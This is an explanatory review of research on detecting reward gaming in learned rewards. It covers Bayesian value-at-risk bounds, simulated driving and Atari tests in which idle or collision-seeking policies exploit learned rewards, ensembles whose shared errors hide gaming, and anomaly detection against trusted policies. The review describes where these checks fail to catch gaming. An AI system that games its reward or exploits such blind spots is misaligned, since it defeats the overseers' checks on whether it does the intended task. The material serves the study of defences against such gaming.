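In *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, 2020), this step takes little extra computation when the reward is linear. The chain has already found the best return for each sample. The evaluation policy's feature counts only have to be calculated once, and its return under each reward is then a single dot product.

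The value at risk at level α is the smallest number z for which Z is at most z with probability α or more. At α = 0.95, the policy's loss exceeds this value only under the worst 5% of the posterior. The term comes from finance, where it describes how much a portfolio might lose.

The obvious estimate from 1,000 samples is the 950th smallest loss, but about half the time that would be too low. Brown and Niekum go further up the sorted list to allow for bad luck in the sampling. Each sample falls below the true value at risk with probability 0.95, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 950 and a standard deviation of 6.9. A normal approximation gives the position to read off for a confidence of 1 − δ:

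k = ⌈Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½⌉ = ⌈950 + 1.645 × 6.89 − 0.5⌉ = 961

Here a standard normal variable falls below z with probability 1 − δ, so z is 1.645 for δ = 0.05, and the brackets mean rounding up. The bound is the 961st smallest loss. An exact binomial calculation gives this position a confidence of about 94%, and the 962nd just over 95%, so the approximation is off by only one position.

The level α concerns uncertainty about which reward the person has, while δ concerns only uncertainty from sampling. With 100,000 samples, k is 95,113, very close to the 95th percentile. But running the chain longer can't correct a wrong posterior. The bound is on loss under the posterior, so it applies to the person only if the features include what the person cares about, the prior is reasonable and the Boltzmann model describes how the person acts.

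### Two hundred gridworlds

Brown and Niekum tested the bound in 200 random 9-by-9 grid worlds, with one of eight features in each cell. A move went in the intended direction 70% of the time and sideways otherwise. Each demonstration was 100 steps long, and the demonstrators were optimal. The evaluation policies in the table came from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, and all the bounds have 95% confidence.

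| Bound | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Worlds in which it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value at risk, α = 0.95 | 0.937 | 0.253 | 0.133 | 98% |
| Value at risk, α = 0.99 | 1.143 | 0.294 | 0.154 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

After a single demonstration, the new bound on regret is 0.937 and the older one is 142.59. No policy in these worlds can have a regret above 10, so the older bound is uninformative at that point. By the published figures, it needs more than 200 demonstrations to fall below 10 and 23,146 to reach 0.937. With the stated settings (eight features, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05), the formula gives about 102 instead of 142.59 and about 11,800 demonstrations instead of 23,146, which doesn't change the conclusion.

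Brown and Niekum also tested the bounds on damaged versions of the optimal policy, which took a wrong action in up to 64 of the 81 states. With one demonstration, only the bound at α = 0.99 stayed reliable for the more heavily damaged policies. With nine, the bounds held more than 95% of the time even for a policy that was wrong in over three quarters of the states. This matters for detecting gaming because a policy that games its reward may behave nothing like the demonstrations.

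The conditions favoured the method. The true weights were drawn from its uniform prior, it had all the right features, and its assumption of near-perfect demonstrators was correct. The results show that the bound is tight when its assumptions hold.

### Ranking a driver that hits cars

The driving test came closer to gaming. A simulated car moved faster than the traffic on a three-lane highway and had to change lanes to avoid other cars. The reward features were the car's lane, with the verge on each side counted as a lane, and whether the car was in a collision. The one demonstration was 100 steps of driving that changed lanes at random and hit nothing. Brown and Niekum compared three policies: one drove safely but preferred the right lane, one stayed on the road but ignored other cars, and one stayed on the road and tried to hit them. The figures are averages over 20 repetitions.

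| Policy | Collisions | Feature-count bound | Value-at-risk bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The feature-count bound rated the safe driver as the riskiest of the three, riskier even than the one that aimed at other cars. The car is always in some lane but only sometimes in a collision, so the largest gap in feature counts was in lane use. The safe driver kept to the right while the demonstrator changed lanes, and the worst-case reward penalises that difference.

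The value-at-risk bound ranked the policies correctly. At each step, the demonstrator could have changed lanes into another car and didn't, which makes rewards that ignore collisions improbable. But the margins are uneven, and the policy that ignores traffic has a bound only 0.24 higher than the safe driver's, despite nearly 14 collisions. Someone who set the acceptable limit at 1.2 would have approved both.

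### Trusting the demonstrator too much

In the gridworlds with perfect demonstrators, Brown and Niekum could set β, the confidence in the demonstrator, to 100. They then made the demonstrators take a random action 20% of the time. With β above 1 and up to 10, the bounds remained highly accurate and were still tighter than the feature-count bound. With β = 50, the bounds were often below the true regret. That value is within the range of 25 to 500 that other researchers had used for expert demonstrations.

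The Boltzmann formula explains the failure. If two actions have Q-values that differ by 0.1, a demonstrator with β = 5 picks the better one with odds of 1.6 to 1, so occasional mistakes are expected. At β = 50, the odds are 148 to 1. A random action then looks like strong evidence that the person wanted its result, and the posterior shifts to rewards that justify the mistake. Raising β also tightens the bounds, so an engineer who tunes β for the tightest bound tends to get an unsafe bound. Brown repeats in 2020 that results get worse with poorer demonstrations unless β is set correctly.

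### What a high bound says about gaming

A policy that is optimal for the most probable reward has no regret under that reward. If its value at risk is high, it does badly under other rewards that also explain the demonstrations. A policy that exploits a part of the reward the demonstrations don't determine should show this pattern. Brown says only that a high value at risk means there is a chance the policy departs significantly from what the demonstrator intended.

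It may also mean only that the policy visits states the demonstrations don't cover. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) give an example from 100 random gridworlds of 64 cells. Each had five demonstrations of five steps, which covered at most 25 cells. They scaled returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy 100, then measured conditional value at risk, here a policy's average return over the worst tenth of the posterior. A policy learned from the demonstrations scored 59.9 on this measure and 75.4 under the true reward. The optimal policy scored −4.1 on the same measure because it crossed cells whose reward the demonstrations left uncertain. A check based on this measure would have approved the learned policy and flagged the optimal one.

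The kitchen arm example shows that the opposite error is also possible. The arm can reach the cup (progress 1, speed 1), stay still, or spin (progress 0, speed 5). The weights are again (a, 1 − a), with every a between 0 and 1 equally likely at the start. The table gives the value at risk at α = 0.95 for two policies after different evidence. A demonstration counts as one choice among the three behaviours.

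| Evidence | Value at risk of reaching | Value at risk of spinning |
|---|---|---|
| The person prefers reaching to staying still | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| One demonstration of reaching, β = 1 | 2.55 | 0.90 |
| One demonstration of reaching, β = 5 | 0.25 | 0.95 |

The comparison in the first row gives no information about a. Under most rewards that remain possible, spinning is the better behaviour, so the bound makes the gaming policy look safer than the right one. A demonstration carries more information than the comparison because the Boltzmann formula weighs the person's choice against every alternative, including spinning, which nobody demonstrated. Someone who valued speed would probably have spun the arm. At β = 5, this evidence is enough to rank the two policies correctly, but at β = 1 it would take more demonstrations.

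If the person cares only about progress, the true regret of spinning is 1, slightly above all three figures in the last column. The figures fall short because that reward is at the end of the range, and a 95% bound leaves out the most extreme 5%. A missing feature, such as one for spilling, is more serious, because a policy that empties the cup on the way can then have a bound close to zero. A high bound is therefore a reason to look at the policy or collect more data, but a low bound is reassuring only as far as the engineer trusts the features and the model of the demonstrator.

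### Letting the robot decide when it has seen enough

Trinh, Chen and Brown turned the bound into a stopping rule in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A person who teaches a robot would find a limit of 0.937 units of return hard to interpret, so they divide the regret by the gap between the best policy and a random one:

normalised regret = (V\* − V^robot) / (V\* − V^random)

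If the best policy returns 10, a random one 2 and the robot 8, the normalised regret is (10 − 8)/(10 − 2) = 0.25. After every demonstration, the robot samples reward functions again, finds the best policy for the most probable one, and bounds the value at risk of that policy's normalised regret. Once the bound is below a threshold the person chose, the robot reports that it has enough demonstrations.

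Their other criterion is for a robot that already has a safe but mediocre policy. It measures the improvement over that baseline, (V^robot − V^base) / V^base. The robot stops when a lower bound on the improvement, taken from the lower tail of the posterior, exceeds a threshold such as 20%. The percentage is meaningful only if the baseline's return is positive.

Trinh and colleagues tested the rules in a gridworld, a driving task, a Lunar Lander game and a task in which the robot must move smoothly around a pit of lava to a goal. For comparison, they adapted two stopping rules from supervised learning. The convergence rule stops when the robot's policy has stayed the same for a set number of demonstrations. The validation rule sets aside some of the demonstrations and stops when the policy agrees with all of those set aside.

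They scored each stopping rule by its F1 score, TP / (TP + ½(FP + FN)), where 1 is the best possible value. A true positive (TP) is a stop when the real regret is below the threshold, a false positive (FP) is a stop that comes too early, and a false negative (FN) is a failure to stop when the policy is already good enough.

In the gridworld and the driving task, the regret bound scored close to 1.00 at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.5. It scored significantly higher than the convergence rule, which often stopped too early because a policy can stay the same when several demonstrations in a row contain the same information. The difference from the validation rule was not significant, but the regret bound needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations in these two tasks, partly because it doesn't have to set any aside. The convergence rule needed a median of 12% fewer than the regret bound in these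 tasks, but more in the two continuous ones. With the improvement criterion, F1 scores were between 0.95 and 1.00 for thresholds from 20% to 60%.

The older guarantees require too many demonstrations to be useful for this purpose. For a threshold of 0.1, Trinh and colleagues calculate that Abbeel and Ng's bound needs 1.6 million demonstrations and Syed and Schapire's needs 3.7 million. These numbers match the formulas with four features, γ = 0.95 and the threshold entered directly as ε. The comparison is not quite fair, because ε is in units of return and the threshold is a fraction. If the best and random policies differed by 5 units of return, Abbeel and Ng's bound would need about 65,000 demonstrations, which is still far more than anyone would record.

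The rule's accuracy stayed above 95% until about 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal, and its false positive rate stayed below 5% until about 20% were. The 20% threshold is the relevant one for safety, because a false positive means a robot is wrongly judged ready.

### Eleven people as demonstrators

Trinh and colleagues also recruited 11 people from a university campus. Each taught a simulated robot six times through an online interface, using each of the three stopping rules once in the gridworld task and once in the driving task. They did not know which rule was in use. In the gridworld, they were given a reward function to teach. In the driving task, they created their own by assigning weights to the lanes, collisions and dirt patches. When the robot signalled that it had enough demonstrations, they viewed its policy and rated from 1 to 5 how well it matched their intentions. The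 threshold for normalised regret was 0.3.

| | Regret bound | Convergence | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of states demonstrated, gridworld | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Share of states demonstrated, driving | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Average rating, gridworld | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Average rating, driving | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The reductions in the number of demonstrations were statistically significant in both tasks, but the differences in ratings were not, with p-values between 0.05 and 0.1. Trinh and colleagues suggest that people used the scale differently. With 11 participants, the study could have missed a real difference, but it provides no evidence that people preferred the policies learned with the regret bound.

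At the same threshold, the regret bound required over 60% fewer demonstrations from people than from simulated teachers, which demonstrated the best action in randomly chosen states. This is probably because people chose more informative states. In the gridworld, 14% of people's demonstrations were suboptimal, compared with 8% in the driving task, where people followed their own rewards. Both rates are within the range that the rule tolerated in simulation. The study measured effort and satisfaction, so it does not establish how often the bound held for real demonstrators.

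### Asking for the right demonstration

The robot can use the same calculation to choose which demonstrations to request. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) compute the value at risk separately for each state from which the robot might start. The robot requests a demonstration from the state where the value at risk is highest, and stops when it is below the limit for every state. The alignment tests also require low regret from every state, not only on average. When Trinh and colleagues let their robot choose states this way, it needed demonstrations from about 13% fewer states than when they were chosen at random.

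Brown, Cui and Niekum also applied the method to a robot learning to set a table. A single demonstration that places a vase in the middle of the table could mean that the vase belongs in the middle, anywhere on the table or next to a cup. The robot requested further demonstrations in arrangements where these readings lead to different placements. The reward was a weighted sum of smooth bumps centred on the objects, so the robot had to learn only a few weights and choose a position, which is much simpler than learning a long movement.

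Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) point out in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that high regret from a starting state may come from a bad choice many steps later, in which case a question about the starting state doesn't address the cause. They instead choose the question whose answer they expect to reveal most about whether the policy's actions are good enough. They prove an upper bound on the expected number of questions needed to bring regret below ε with posterior probability at least 1 − δ, the first such result for demonstrators who make mistakes.

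Like the limits in the older guarantees, this one is far too high to use for planning. For a gridworld of 100 cells with four actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and both ε and δ at 0.1, the formula gives about 1.5 trillion questions. In the paper's experiment with a world of that size and two possible starting cells, a version of the method that gives more weight to frequently visited states reached the target within 50 questions. Choosing questions by value at risk worked less well in that world but about equally well in a smaller one where the robot could start anywhere. The guarantee is a statement about the posterior and assumes that β is known.

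### Towards continuous control

Sampling is slow because the algorithm has to solve the whole task again for every candidate reward. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues avoid this by learning a distribution over Q-values and working back to the rewards:

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[max over a′ of Q(s′,a′)]

Computing a reward from Q-values takes one step, whereas computing Q-values from a reward requires solving the task. The method approximates the posterior with normal distributions whose parameters come from a neural network. It works in Lunar Lander and simulated highway driving, and also from the images of two Atari games.

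If a fast method's posterior is too narrow, the regret bounds calculated from it will tend to be too low. In the 100 gridworlds, where slow sampling provides a reference, the new method's 90% intervals contained the true reward 90.1% of the time, compared with 52.1% for an earlier fast method. The new method was less accurate at the extremes. Policies chosen for their return in the worst tenth of the posterior scored 49.7 with the new method and 62.1 with slow sampling. Value at risk depends on those extremes, so good 90% intervals aren't enough to make it reliable.

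In Lunar Lander, the robot learned much faster from questions chosen by value at risk than from random ones. The experiment measured the return of the learned policies, not whether a bound on their regret held.

All these methods assume that demonstrators know what their actions will do. But a person who thinks the jug is empty may lift it too fast even if they don't care about speed. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) estimate the person's reward and beliefs about the environment together, using simulated robots with continuous movements. They consider it feasible to calculate the full posterior, but calculate only the single most probable combination, from which value at risk cannot be calculated.

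Wei and colleagues, the two teams led by Bajgar, and Trinh and colleagues did not test a regret bound on a physical robot, but Trinh's team lists what such a test would require. The robot would have to share the demonstrator's features, translate the person's states and actions correctly into its own, and be able to find a good policy for each reward it considers. They call these assumptions strong, but common in research on robots that learn from people.

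## Simulated tests of performance bounds on policies that game the reward

Solving the task again for every candidate reward is feasible in a gridworld but not when the robot or player sees only images. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) used a method called Bayesian Reward Extrapolation, which samples rewards without solving the task. They used the samples to look for policies that game the reward, and tested the method on five Atari games with the hidden game score as the true reward. An early version appeared in a workshop paper by Brown and Niekum (2019), *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*.

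### Sampling rewards from images

For each game, Brown and colleagues used 12 recordings of a partly trained agent and masked the score and the number of lives on the screen. They ranked the recordings by their true scores, which gave 66 pairs whose labels were free of human error.

A neural network first learns to summarise the screen in 64 numbers, which become the features φ(s). These features don't need to be labelled by hand, because the recordings contain the answers to most of the training tasks. The network learns to predict which action the player took between two screens, how many steps separate two screens, and what happens next. It also learns to redraw the screen from the 64 numbers and to predict which of two clips comes from the better recording. The tasks favour different features. For example, predicting the action requires only information about the player's own movement,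 while estimating the time between two screens requires some measure of long-term progress.

Brown and colleagues then freeze the features and learn only the last layer of weights, so the reward is again linear, R(s) = w·φ(s). The total reward of a recording is w·Φ, where Φ is the sum of the features over all its steps. They calculate Φ once for each recording and store it.

The older method was slow because it calculated Q-values for every candidate reward. Brown and colleagues avoid this by using the rankings instead of the demonstrator's actions. The probability of the rankings is the product of the Bradley-Terry probabilities for the 66 pairs, with w·Φ as each recording's return. Testing a new set of weights takes only 12 dot products of 64 numbers each, and the Markov chain otherwise works as before. A laptop draws 100,000 samples in about five minutes, whereas the older formula would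 take more than ten hours per sample on a powerful graphics card.

However, rankings can carry less information than good demonstrations. In 100 small gridworlds, policies learned from two ranked random executions had an average regret of 1.779, compared with 0.044 for the older method with two optimal demonstrations. With 20 ranked executions, average regret was 0.006, compared with 0.009 for the older method with 20 demonstrations.

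### One matrix product per policy

As with the regret bound, Brown and colleagues need to estimate a policy's feature counts, μ(π), only once, and here they use 100 runs. They stack the sampled weights as the rows of a matrix W, and the product Wμ(π) gives the policy's return under each sampled reward.

With three sampled rewards for the kitchen arm, the products look like this.

| Sampled weights (progress, speed) | Return of reaching, counts (1, 1) | Return of spinning, counts (0, 5) |
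|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| (0.96, −0.28) | 0.68 | −1.4 |
| Average | 1.16 | 1.87 |

Staying still has a return of 0, and all three rewards fit a person's preference for reaching over staying still. Spinning has a higher average return than reaching but a lower worst case, so an engineer who looked only at the average would choose spinning.

For the bound, Brown and colleagues take the 5% quantile of the returns. The policy's return is at least this high under 95% of the posterior. This is value at risk again, but as a lower bound on return rather than an upper bound on regret, so it doesn't require finding the best policy for each reward.

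Replacing the regret bound with a lower bound on return can change whether a gaming policy looks safer than the intended one. In the earlier kitchen example, where the only comparison was between reaching and staying still, the regret bound was 0.75 for spinning and 3.75 for reaching, so spinning looked safer. Under the same posterior, reaching returns 1 whatever the weights are, while spinning returns between 0 and 5 and has a 5% quantile of 0.25, so the lower bound on return ranks reaching first. This bound favours behaviour whose value varies little across the sampled rewards, which tends to be similar to the recordings. But it doesn't show how much better another policy could be. Its scale is also arbitrary, because Brown and colleagues fix the length of the weight vector at one, so it is useful for comparing policies but not for predicting a game score.

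### Doing nothing in Beam Rider

Brown and colleagues trained an agent on the true score and saved four policies, A to D, at successive stages of training. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, the predicted returns followed the true scores closely, but so did the length of play. Better players survive longer, so a reward function that gives a small positive reward at every step would explain the rankings quite well. The sampler also rejected any weights that gave the worst recording a negative return, which probably favoured such reward functions.

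To exploit this, they added a policy that never acts. The ship then survives until the emulator stops the game.

| Policy | Mean predicted return | 5% quantile | True score | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 480.6 | 1,373 |
| B | 22.7 | 11.9 | 703.4 | 1,413 |
| C | 45.5 | 24.9 | 1,828.5 | 2,390 |
| D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 | 2,965 |
| Does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | 99,994 |

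The do-nothing policy has the highest mean and by far the lowest quantile. Its mean predicted reward is about 0.001 per step, compared with 0.019 for policy D, but it collects that reward for 34 times as long. Its quantile is −0.016 per step. The sampled rewards differ only slightly in the value they assign to an idle step, but over nearly 100,000 steps these differences add up to a very large spread.

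### Breakout and Seaquest

The result was mixed in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The do-nothing policy never releases the ball. Brown and colleagues also tested a policy trained on the most probable reward in the posterior, and that policy played very well.

| Policy | True score | 5% quantile at first | 5% quantile after two more rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
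| A | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B | 15.8 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| C | 27.7 | 5.8 | 12.1 |
| D | 41.2 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
| Trained on the learned reward | 401.0 | −370.2 | 289.1 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 1.0 | −13.5 |

At first, the do-nothing policy had a higher bound than the weakest ordinary policy, and the best policy had the lowest bound. Choosing which policy to reject by the lowest bound would have rejected the best policy and kept the do-nothing one. Brown and colleagues suggest that the best policy looked risky because it did things the recordings didn't show. The best recording scored only 32, and the rankings didn't rule out the possibility that hitting the upper layers of bricks was bad.

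A low bound therefore indicates unfamiliar behaviour, which may be good or bad, and a person watching the game can easily tell which. Brown and colleagues took one game from each of the two policies, ranked the good one above all 12 recordings and the idle one below them, and repeated the sampling. The last column gives the results. This correction takes little work, but the two policies that improved or fell were the ones whose games had just been ranked, so the test doesn't show that the new posterior would catch a different kind of gaming.

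In Seaquest, a submarine game, the bound clearly failed to expose the do-nothing policy. The policy again survived for 99,994 steps and scored 0, but its bound was 842.5, while the bounds of policies A to D were between 10.8 and 25.4. Almost all the sampled rewards favoured survival, so there was little disagreement among them to detect. Adding one ranked 3,000-step segment of idling lowered the do-nothing policy's bound to −578.2, well below the others. This fix requires a person to think of idling first, or a program to generate the suspect behaviour.

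In the remaining games, Enduro and Space Invaders, doing nothing doesn't prolong play. The idle policy already had a lower mean than policies A to D, so the lower bound wasn't needed to detect it. In the three games where idling does exploit the learned reward, the idle policy's lower bound fell below those of all four ordinary policies only once.

Dividing each published bound by the average number of steps would have placed the idling policy below the ordinary policies in all three games. The margin in Seaquest is small, with 0.0084 per step for idling and 0.0100 for the lowest ordinary policy. The division also discards useful information, since surviving is part of playing well, and it ranks the best Breakout policy lowest among the ordinary ones. It still seems worthwhile as a quick check for rewards that a policy can earn just by surviving.

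### Pretending to play

One of the researchers also played several games in deliberately different ways. In Beam Rider, each performance lasted 1,000 steps, so survival could not affect the ranking. Good play scored 1,092 with a bound of 5.8, and poor play scored 396 with a bound of 4.5. Pretending to play, by constantly moving and firing while trying to miss the enemies, scored 176 with a bound of 2.4. Seeking out enemy bullets without shooting scored 0 with a bound of 0.8. The bounds followed the same order as the scores, so the learned reward evidently reflected more than busy movement.

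The bounds also correctly ranked four styles of driving in Enduro, a racing game, where ramming other cars had the lowest bound. In Space Invaders, the length of the performances again distorted the ranking. Hiding behind a barrier without firing scored 0 but had a bound of 39.0, higher than the 25.9 for shooting at only two columns of aliens, which scored 315. When Brown and colleagues compared only the first 600 steps, the three highest-scoring performances had the three highest bounds. Each style appears only once and one person played them all, so these demonstrations don't show how often the method works.

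Reward gaming normally arises from training on a learned reward, but neither the idle policies nor these performances came from such training. The appendix has one example that did, a Beam Rider policy produced by an earlier version of the method. The policy moved rapidly left and right and stayed between two lanes of enemy fire.

| Policy, first 2,000 steps | 5% quantile | True score |
|---|---|---|
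| Trained on the true score | 19.5 | 2,135.2 |
| Trained on the most probable learned reward | 38.1 | 649.4 |
| Moves left and right | 10.2 | 2.2 |

The bound correctly ranks the gaming policy last, but that policy had exploited an earlier reward, not the posterior used to compute the bound. The policy trained on a reward sampled from the current posterior has the highest bound, although its true score is less than a third of the best one. Training on one sampled reward tends to raise the return under similar rewards too. An engineer would most want to check this kind of policy.

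### Ensembles and dropout

Ensembles and dropout are alternatives to posterior sampling for measuring uncertainty. An ensemble is several networks trained from different random starting points, and their disagreement measures the uncertainty. Dropout uses one network and randomly switches off some of its weights during both training and evaluation, so each random pattern gives a slightly different reward. Brown and colleagues compared their method with an ensemble of five reward networks and with 50 dropout patterns applied to the last layer.

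The table gives the 5% quantiles in the three games where idling prolongs play. In each cell, the first number is the lowest among policies A to D and the second is for the policy that does nothing. Scales differ between methods, so only comparisons within a cell are meaningful.

| Game | Bayesian Reward Extrapolation | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 7.9 / −1,557.1 | −304.0 / −5,643.7 | −1.5 / −3,385.7 |
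| Breakout | 0.5 / 1.0 | −2,140.0 / −95,987.2 | 5.2 / 3,912.4 |
| Seaquest | 10.8 / 842.5 | −889.3 / −28,209.7 | 49.5 / 10,478.5 |

The ensemble is the only method that puts idling last every time, but in Breakout this seems to be an accident of length. Its mean prediction for the idle policy comes to −0.39 per step. For a policy with a true score of 388.9, it is also −0.39 per step. The networks simply gave long games low totals, and they rated that excellent policy below all four ordinary ones. Brown and colleagues conclude that the ensemble sometimes fails to produce meaningful predictions. (The idle Breakout games lasted 7,000 steps in the test of their own method and 99,994 in the other two, so the comparison isn't exact.)

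Dropout missed idling in both Breakout and Seaquest. Brown and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the spread from dropout doesn't shrink as data accumulate, so it may not measure the uncertainty that comes from having too little data. No method was reliable across these games. Each game included only one obvious kind of gaming, so the comparison can't establish which method is best in general.

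### When every sampled reward has the same gap

Bayesian Reward Extrapolation samples rewards that all use the same 64 frozen features, so none of them can account for something those features miss. If the kitchen arm's features don't capture spilling, a careful reach and one that empties the cup have equal feature counts and therefore identical bounds, and the spread across the sampled rewards doesn't reveal the difference.

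Ranking doesn't correct the problem either. If a person prefers the careful reach, the Bradley-Terry formula gives that answer a probability of one half under every w, so the posterior doesn't change. The engineer might notice that the person consistently prefers the careful reach even though the model predicts even odds. Ten such answers in a row would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times. Brown and colleagues list detecting a missing feature as future work, and say their bounds are safe only if the features are good, the preferences are accurate and the sampling has converged.

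*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) explains that Bayesian methods treat human input as evidence about which of the robot's candidate rewards is correct, without considering whether any of them is. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), the robot also checks for this problem. When a low estimate of β suggests a missing feature, the robot stops updating the reward and learns a new feature.

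A posterior can also assign high probability to a wrong conclusion about a feature it includes. Demonstrators can't attend to everything, so one who is concentrating on keeping a cup upright may let the robot pass a laptop at varying distances. *Robots That Know What to Ask* notes that standard methods read such variation as evidence that the distance doesn't matter. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot replaces what it inferred about such features from the demonstrations with a flat prior, then asks for preferences. In simulation, this raised the normalised true reward of the selected trajectories by an average of 13% after five questions. It also helped in a study with 12 people, although there the researchers told the robot which feature the demonstrators had neglected.

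### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the problem of shared errors a simple form. Suppose each of J reward models has an error made up of a shared part c and an individual part u, all independent of each other. Then:

variance of the average model's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = (1 − 1/J) × Var(u)

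The disagreement between the models doesn't depend on their shared error. With five models, and a variance of 1 for both the shared and individual errors, the average has an error variance of 1.2 and the disagreement is 0.8. If the variance of the shared error rises to 10, the error variance of the average rises to 10.2, but the disagreement stays at 0.8. Adding more models reduces only the contribution of the individual errors to the average.

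No calculation on the scores alone can recover the error that all the models share. If the true quality of a behaviour were higher by some amount and every model's error were lower by the same amount, the scores would be identical. Afrin and Shihab prove that identifying the shared error requires an outside measurement or a further assumption. For the kitchen arm, a scale under the cup might provide that measurement. Noise in the measurement would look like an error shared by all the models, so Afrin and Shihab propose using two measurements with independent errors. They write about language models that judge text, but this part of their argument doesn't depend on what the models are judging.

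Two other papers on language models reach compatible conclusions. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on it approaches the one that the average reward would produce, which is the wrong policy if the members share a bias. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) finds that ensembles reduce reward gaming without eliminating it. The members of its more varied ensembles differ from the start of pretraining, while the members of the others differ only in the final stage of training. The samples in Bayesian Reward Extrapolation differ only in the last layer, so they are probably more alike than the members of either kind of ensemble.

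In robotics, reward models trained by different methods may still share errors. *Position* describes a robot that lifts a lid and knocks it into a bowl it was told to avoid. Three visual reward models, trained in quite different ways, all gave rising rewards during the collision, so an engineer who relied on their agreement would have had no reason to look at the recording.

### Uncertainty in recent robot learning

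Recent methods often build uncertainty into training instead of checking the policy afterwards. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides the estimated value of each action by 1 + λU, where U combines disagreement among several value networks with disagreement among simulated annotators, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In a 10-by-10 gridworld with three cells that gave a misleading reward, visits to those cells fell from about 4,290 to 274 over the last 100 episodes, a reduction of 93.6%. The mean reward also fell, from 165.87 to 1.23. Since reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, this low mean leaves it unclear how often the agent still completed the task.

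Singha states the key assumption that the expected error in the reward is no larger than some increasing function of the uncertainty. An error that all the networks and annotators share breaks this assumption. The formula also works only for positive values. If an action is worth −2, dividing by 2 raises its score to −1, so greater uncertainty makes a bad action look better.

Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, use disagreement in the opposite way, adding a bonus where their reward networks disagree so that a simulated drone explores those states and later comparisons can cover them. Their policies reached 88.4% of the performance of one trained on a hand-written reward, compared with 55.2% for a standard preference method. They also flew a real drone. The bonus makes sense while new labels keep arriving, but with a frozen reward it would push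 the policy towards the states where the reward is least trustworthy.

Merk and colleagues also found that the networks could converge on nearly identical predictions. They therefore added a training term that pulls the average spread between predictions towards a preset target. They also reset the network that did worst on the newest preferences before each round of retraining. The size of the spread then depends partly on the designer's target, which makes it hard to use as an absolute measure of risk.

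A reward model can also withhold reward when its confidence is low. In Yang, Wang and colleagues' *RARM* (2026), a network compares short clips of a robot's attempt with clips from one successful demonstration. The robot earns a reward only if the best match exceeds a confidence threshold and lies further along the demonstration than any earlier match. In one pair of cloth-folding recordings, the failed attempt earned half as much reward as the successful one with the threshold, and about 1.89 times as much without it.

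After 90 training attempts on a physical two-armed robot, the policy trained with this reward folded clothes in 25 of 30 trials, compared with 9 for another visual reward model and 7 for a simple success signal. These rewards differ in more than the threshold, but removing the threshold also made training worse in two simulated tasks. The method tolerates changes in speed and recovery from disturbances, but Yang and colleagues leave open how to cover distinct ways of doing a task. They also warn that the camera may miss a loose grasp or a small change in contact, and such a failure could still match the demonstration with high confidence.

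## Simulated tests of checks against trusted policies, reference rewards and synthetic behaviour

Posterior samples and ensembles can't reveal an error that all their rewards share. Finding such an error requires an outside source of information, such as a trusted older policy, a second reward function for the same task, a person who will judge more behaviour, or a simulator in which irrelevant details can change. Researchers have built checks that use each of these and tested them mostly in simulation, where they know the true reward.

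### Sudden drops in the true reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied how gaming changes as policies become more capable. They wrote nine imperfect rewards by hand for simulators of road traffic, a COVID-19 epidemic, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policies with neural networks of very different sizes. For five of the nine rewards, the true reward dropped as policies became more capable, and four of those drops were sudden.

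In one traffic task, the policy controls cars that join a highway from a ramp. The true reward depends on commute times, but the policy is trained on average speed. Policies with small networks merge and slow the other cars slightly. Above a certain network size, the policy stops its cars on the ramp and never merges. Average speed rises because the highway has far more cars than the ramp, but the cars on the ramp never finish their commutes. Extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted this behaviour.

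Gaming also occurred when the two rewards were fairly well correlated. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 executions of each policy and found it negative only in the task where average speed replaced commute time.

### Distance from a trusted policy

Because trends gave so little warning, Pan and colleagues proposed a detection task called Polynomaly. A detector receives a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable but not optimal, and a suspect policy. It must classify the suspect policy as acceptable or problematic without access to the true reward.

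Their baseline detectors run the suspect policy and, at regular intervals, calculate what the trusted policy would do in the same state. One measure of the gap between the two sets of action probabilities, p and q, is the Hellinger distance:

H = ½ Σ (√p − √q)²

The distance H is 0 when the two policies give each action the same probability and 1 when they have no action in common. If the trusted policy slows the kitchen arm near the cup with probability 0.9 and the suspect does so with probability 0.5, H is about 0.11. The suspect's anomaly score is either the mean or the range of these distances over its executions.

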